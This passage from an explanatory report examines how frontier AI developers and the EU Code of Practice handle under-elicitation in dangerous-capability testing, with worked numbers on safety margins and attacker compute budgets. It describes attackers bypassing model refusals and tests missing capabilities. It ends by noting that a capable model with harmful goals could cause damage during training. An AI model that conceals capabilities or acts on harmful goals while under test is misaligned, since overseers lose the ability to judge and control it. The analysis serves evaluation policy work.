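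Version 2.0 also lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed work after completing one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. The change probably makes each test better, but it also gives outsiders up to six months to find better elicitation methods before Anthropic tests again.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

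The most detailed elicitation requirements are in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources for their findings to indicate what realistic attackers could do. It had to assume that someone might steal the model or get round its refusals, so it had to test versions without safety training. At a minimum, testers would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

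Anthropic also included some headroom in case someone stole the model and improved it in the months after the test. The headroom covered only methods available to a moderately resourced group, not those that need confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure, so it left out much of what a state could do. Anthropic described gains from future improvements to the model as very difficult to estimate. It had no unit for progress in elicitation, so it counted calendar months.

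Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to treat a model as having reached a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule helps protect against under-elicitation because visibly weak testing becomes a reason to add stronger safeguards. If a policy instead requires proof of danger, weak testing makes it easier to release a model without them. Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established that the model had reached the biological weapons threshold.

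The rule protects only against doubts the developer recognises. A team that has overlooked a good scaffold may believe it has made its case. The developer also judges its own case, and version 2.2 gave the final decision to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out this capability was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required a similar analysis only for models above the threshold. In this respect, Anthropic treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

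### What the 2026 policy asks for

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly released models and some internal ones. In each report, it must present its capability tests and other evidence, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and discuss whether it believes its models have crossed any thresholds. Anthropic also commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case that a model is dangerous.

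Anthropic sets neither a numerical buffer nor a minimum standard for elicitation in version 3.4. It explains that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The elicitation behind a Risk Report could still be excellent, but readers can no longer check it against requirements like those in version 2.2.

Two of the thresholds do include budget information. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programs. Models can reach the threshold for automated AI research by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the competitive cost. If a piece of research costs $1,000 in salaries, a model that needs $4,000 of computation to do it would be within that limit, but a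 test capped at $100 would miss this capability.

Outside reviewers might notice weak elicitation that the developer has missed. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, but version 3.4 requires a full external review only when a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one.

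*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI's commentary on the February rewrite, welcomes the transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it will not follow. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

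### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability threshold as a safety margin. The alert is supposed to go off when a model might reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests. In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the capability threshold and sped up its work on safeguards.

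An alert threshold gives the developer time to prepare, but poor elicitation delays the alert as well as the final verdict. If the alert threshold is 40%, the capability threshold is 50% and the elicitation gap is 12 points, a model with a true success rate of 51% scores 39% and reaches neither threshold. The distance between the two thresholds has to cover both the elicitation gap and the progress expected before the next test.

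In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI relies mainly on the strong elicitation described earlier. This narrows the gap between measured and actual capability but doesn't add a fixed safety margin for the gap that remains.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers who sign it to keep a safety margin that allows for the limits of their evaluations, including under-elicitation, and for improvements in the model after the assessment. The developer decides the size of the margin. The chapter also requires developers' elicitation to at least match that of the relevant misuse actors.

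Other parts of the Code make it harder for developers to keep relying on an old test. Developers have to run lighter tests at set points during a model's life, which they can define by elapsed time, training computation or inference computation. For example, a developer could schedule a new test each time it raises users' token budget tenfold. Assessments should also account for the software around the model and the computing resources available when people use it. For risks divided into levels, developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level their models have reached so far.

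Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the Act in ways other than following the Code. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Because there is no standard margin, a regulator has to judge each developer's reasons for the margin it chose, so those reasons matter more than whether the developer has a margin at all.

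### Projecting results to an attacker's budget

In the No Priors interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that most safety policies omit the most important setting of the test, the inference budget at which to judge a model. He explains that developers wrote many of these policies when extra inference computation made little difference. GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10, whereas current models can do much more with $10,000 than with $10. Brown adds that some policies do better than others.

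In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) estimates that safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. Anthropic's 2023 budget of $1,000 per attempt was above the typical figure but only one ten-thousandth of what such a state could spend. Brown proposes that testers measure how performance rises with computation and project the curve to a budget they cannot afford to test. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also proposes that developers update their policies to account for realistic use of large budgets.

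Going from $100 to $10 million is a 100,000-fold increase, or five tenfold steps. Suppose a model scores 40% at $100 per task, and the threshold is 50%. The projection depends almost entirely on how many points the model gains with each step:

| Gain per tenfold increase in budget | Projected score at $10 million | Projected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 40.5% | below the threshold |
| 1 point | 45% | below the threshold |
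| 3 points | 55% | above the threshold |
| 12 points | 100% | above the threshold |

The smallest and largest gains are roughly those that McFadyen and colleagues found on HealthBench and FrontierMath. A tester who measured scores at $1, $10 and $100 would have to predict the effect of five more tenfold budget increases from the effect of two. If the estimated gain per increase were off by two points, the projection would be off by 10, enough to change the verdict. A straight line also cannot continue past 100%, and the evidence described earlier suggests that gains often slow at large budgets.

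Brown acknowledges that there has been little research on such projections, and suggests the subject to academics. He also notes that if a model can work on a task for a month, the only way to be sure what it will achieve is to run it for a month. Testers could still run a few tasks with very large budgets to check whether the projection holds. One attempt at each of AISI's 71 short hacking exercises would cost $710,000 in total at $10,000 per attempt, or $710 million at $10 million per attempt.

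An attacker can also divide a large budget among many attempts. With $10 million, a state could make 100,000 attempts at $100 each. If each independent attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, at least one is almost certain to succeed. A tester who made 200 attempts would have a 98% chance of seeing no successes. The tester would then calculate a 95% upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate, which looks reassuringly low but is 150 times the true rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, which would cost $3 million. This gap matters most when failed attempts do the attacker little harm and success is easy to recognise.

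*Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, an article by Cerruti on the AI platform Hugging Face, adds that attackers will spend more when they expect to gain more. They can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve their attacks, and concentrate computation on the most promising. Cerruti wants evaluators to report risk at several levels of effort and to state the conditions under which each safety claim applies.

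A tester could use Cerruti's argument to choose a budget when the attacker is a criminal instead of a state. Suppose a successful attack would earn $1 million, and a model succeeds 5% of the time with $100 of computation. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points, it adds $50,000 to the expected earnings. The attacker keeps doubling as long as the next doubling costs less than that, and stops at $51,200, where the success rate is 50%. A test limited to $100 would have found a rate of only 5%. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows how the success rate rises with spending, but even a rough version is a better basis for choosing a budget than the cost of last year's test.

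Projection also helps developers prepare for attackers who have little money. Brown expects that abilities that cost $1 million to elicit today might cost $100 next year. A developer that tests a few tasks at the higher budget may therefore learn what ordinary users will soon be able to do, and can prepare safeguards in advance.

### Would one correction factor work?

The results of McFadyen and colleagues are a poor basis for a regulator to require every developer to add the same number of points to its test scores. Their average gain on FrontierMath was about 12 points, with a spread of 11. Adding 12 points would be far too large a correction for programming tests that already have generous budgets.

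Even within one field, the average can be wrong for almost every model. Suppose half of all models would gain 1 point from better elicitation and the other half 23, which gives the same average and spread as on FrontierMath. With a threshold of 50%, a uniform 12-point correction could produce these two errors:

- The first model scores 40% and has a true rate of 41%. Its corrected score is 52%, so the developer stops it unnecessarily.
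- The second model scores 35% and has a true rate of 58%. Its corrected score is 47%, so the developer wrongly passes it.

In this example, a uniform correction does reduce the typical error in the score (the root mean squared error), from about 16 points to 11. The next table shows the verdicts if the developer tests 100 such models whose true success rates are spread evenly from 25% to 75%. It leaves out random error.

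| Points added to every score | False passes | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 12 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| 23 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

The corrections barely reduce the number of wrong verdicts and mostly replace false passes with false alarms. If a false pass does more damage than a false alarm, adding 23 points is the best of these options, although it overcorrects half of the models by 22 points. For the same reason, a safety margin should usually be larger than the average gap.

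To reduce both kinds of error, the developer has to learn which models have the large gap. It could measure how fast each model's score is rising at the token cap, test several scaffolds, or have a second team try to improve the score. Data from older models is a weaker guide. MIRI reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A correction based on the largest budget that helped last year's models could be too small for this year's.

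A uniform correction is also harder to manipulate. A developer that chooses its own correction for each model has an incentive to choose a small one, especially when it is waiting to release the model. A regulator could set a cautious default for each type of task and let a developer reduce it only by showing that a particular model has a smaller gap, through re-tests or an independent team's work. Developers would then have a reason to measure the gap, because better evidence could lead to a more favourable verdict.

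### What wide margins cost

A wide margin leads developers to put safeguards on models that do not need them. Those safeguards may block a biologist's legitimate questions or limit who can use the model, and the developer has to pay for them. In the example of 100 models, 50 are truly below the threshold, and adding 23 points to every score flags 22 of them for safeguards.

A margin also means that safeguards are required earlier. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would require safeguards about ten months before models reach the level of real concern. This may be a small burden if the safeguards are ready. Otherwise, the developer has to delay a release or pause training for a danger that may still be most of a year away.

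Under version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic would have paused training after an alarm unless the necessary security was in place. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would have had to write new tests and update the policy before continuing. A company that goes through this several times for harmless models will be tempted to narrow the safety margin or stop trusting the alarm.

Competition increases the downsides of such delays. Anthropic argues in version 3.4 that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the result could be less safe overall. This argument supports applying margins across the industry. It is weaker against a margin that only leads one company to run further tests or prepare its safeguards earlier, since neither requires a pause.

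The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Google DeepMind's alert led to faster work on safeguards, and the lighter tests in the EU Code can lead to a fuller assessment. A developer can use a wide margin for steps like these, because a false alarm wastes only some staff time and computation. It can use a narrower margin for withholding a release, and use the additional tests to find out whether the model has a large elicitation gap before deciding.

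Starting earlier would leave more time for those tests. Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training instead of just before release. Another reason, according to Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, is that a capable model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal tests. A safety margin that affects only the release decision, however wide, would come too late to prevent that damage.
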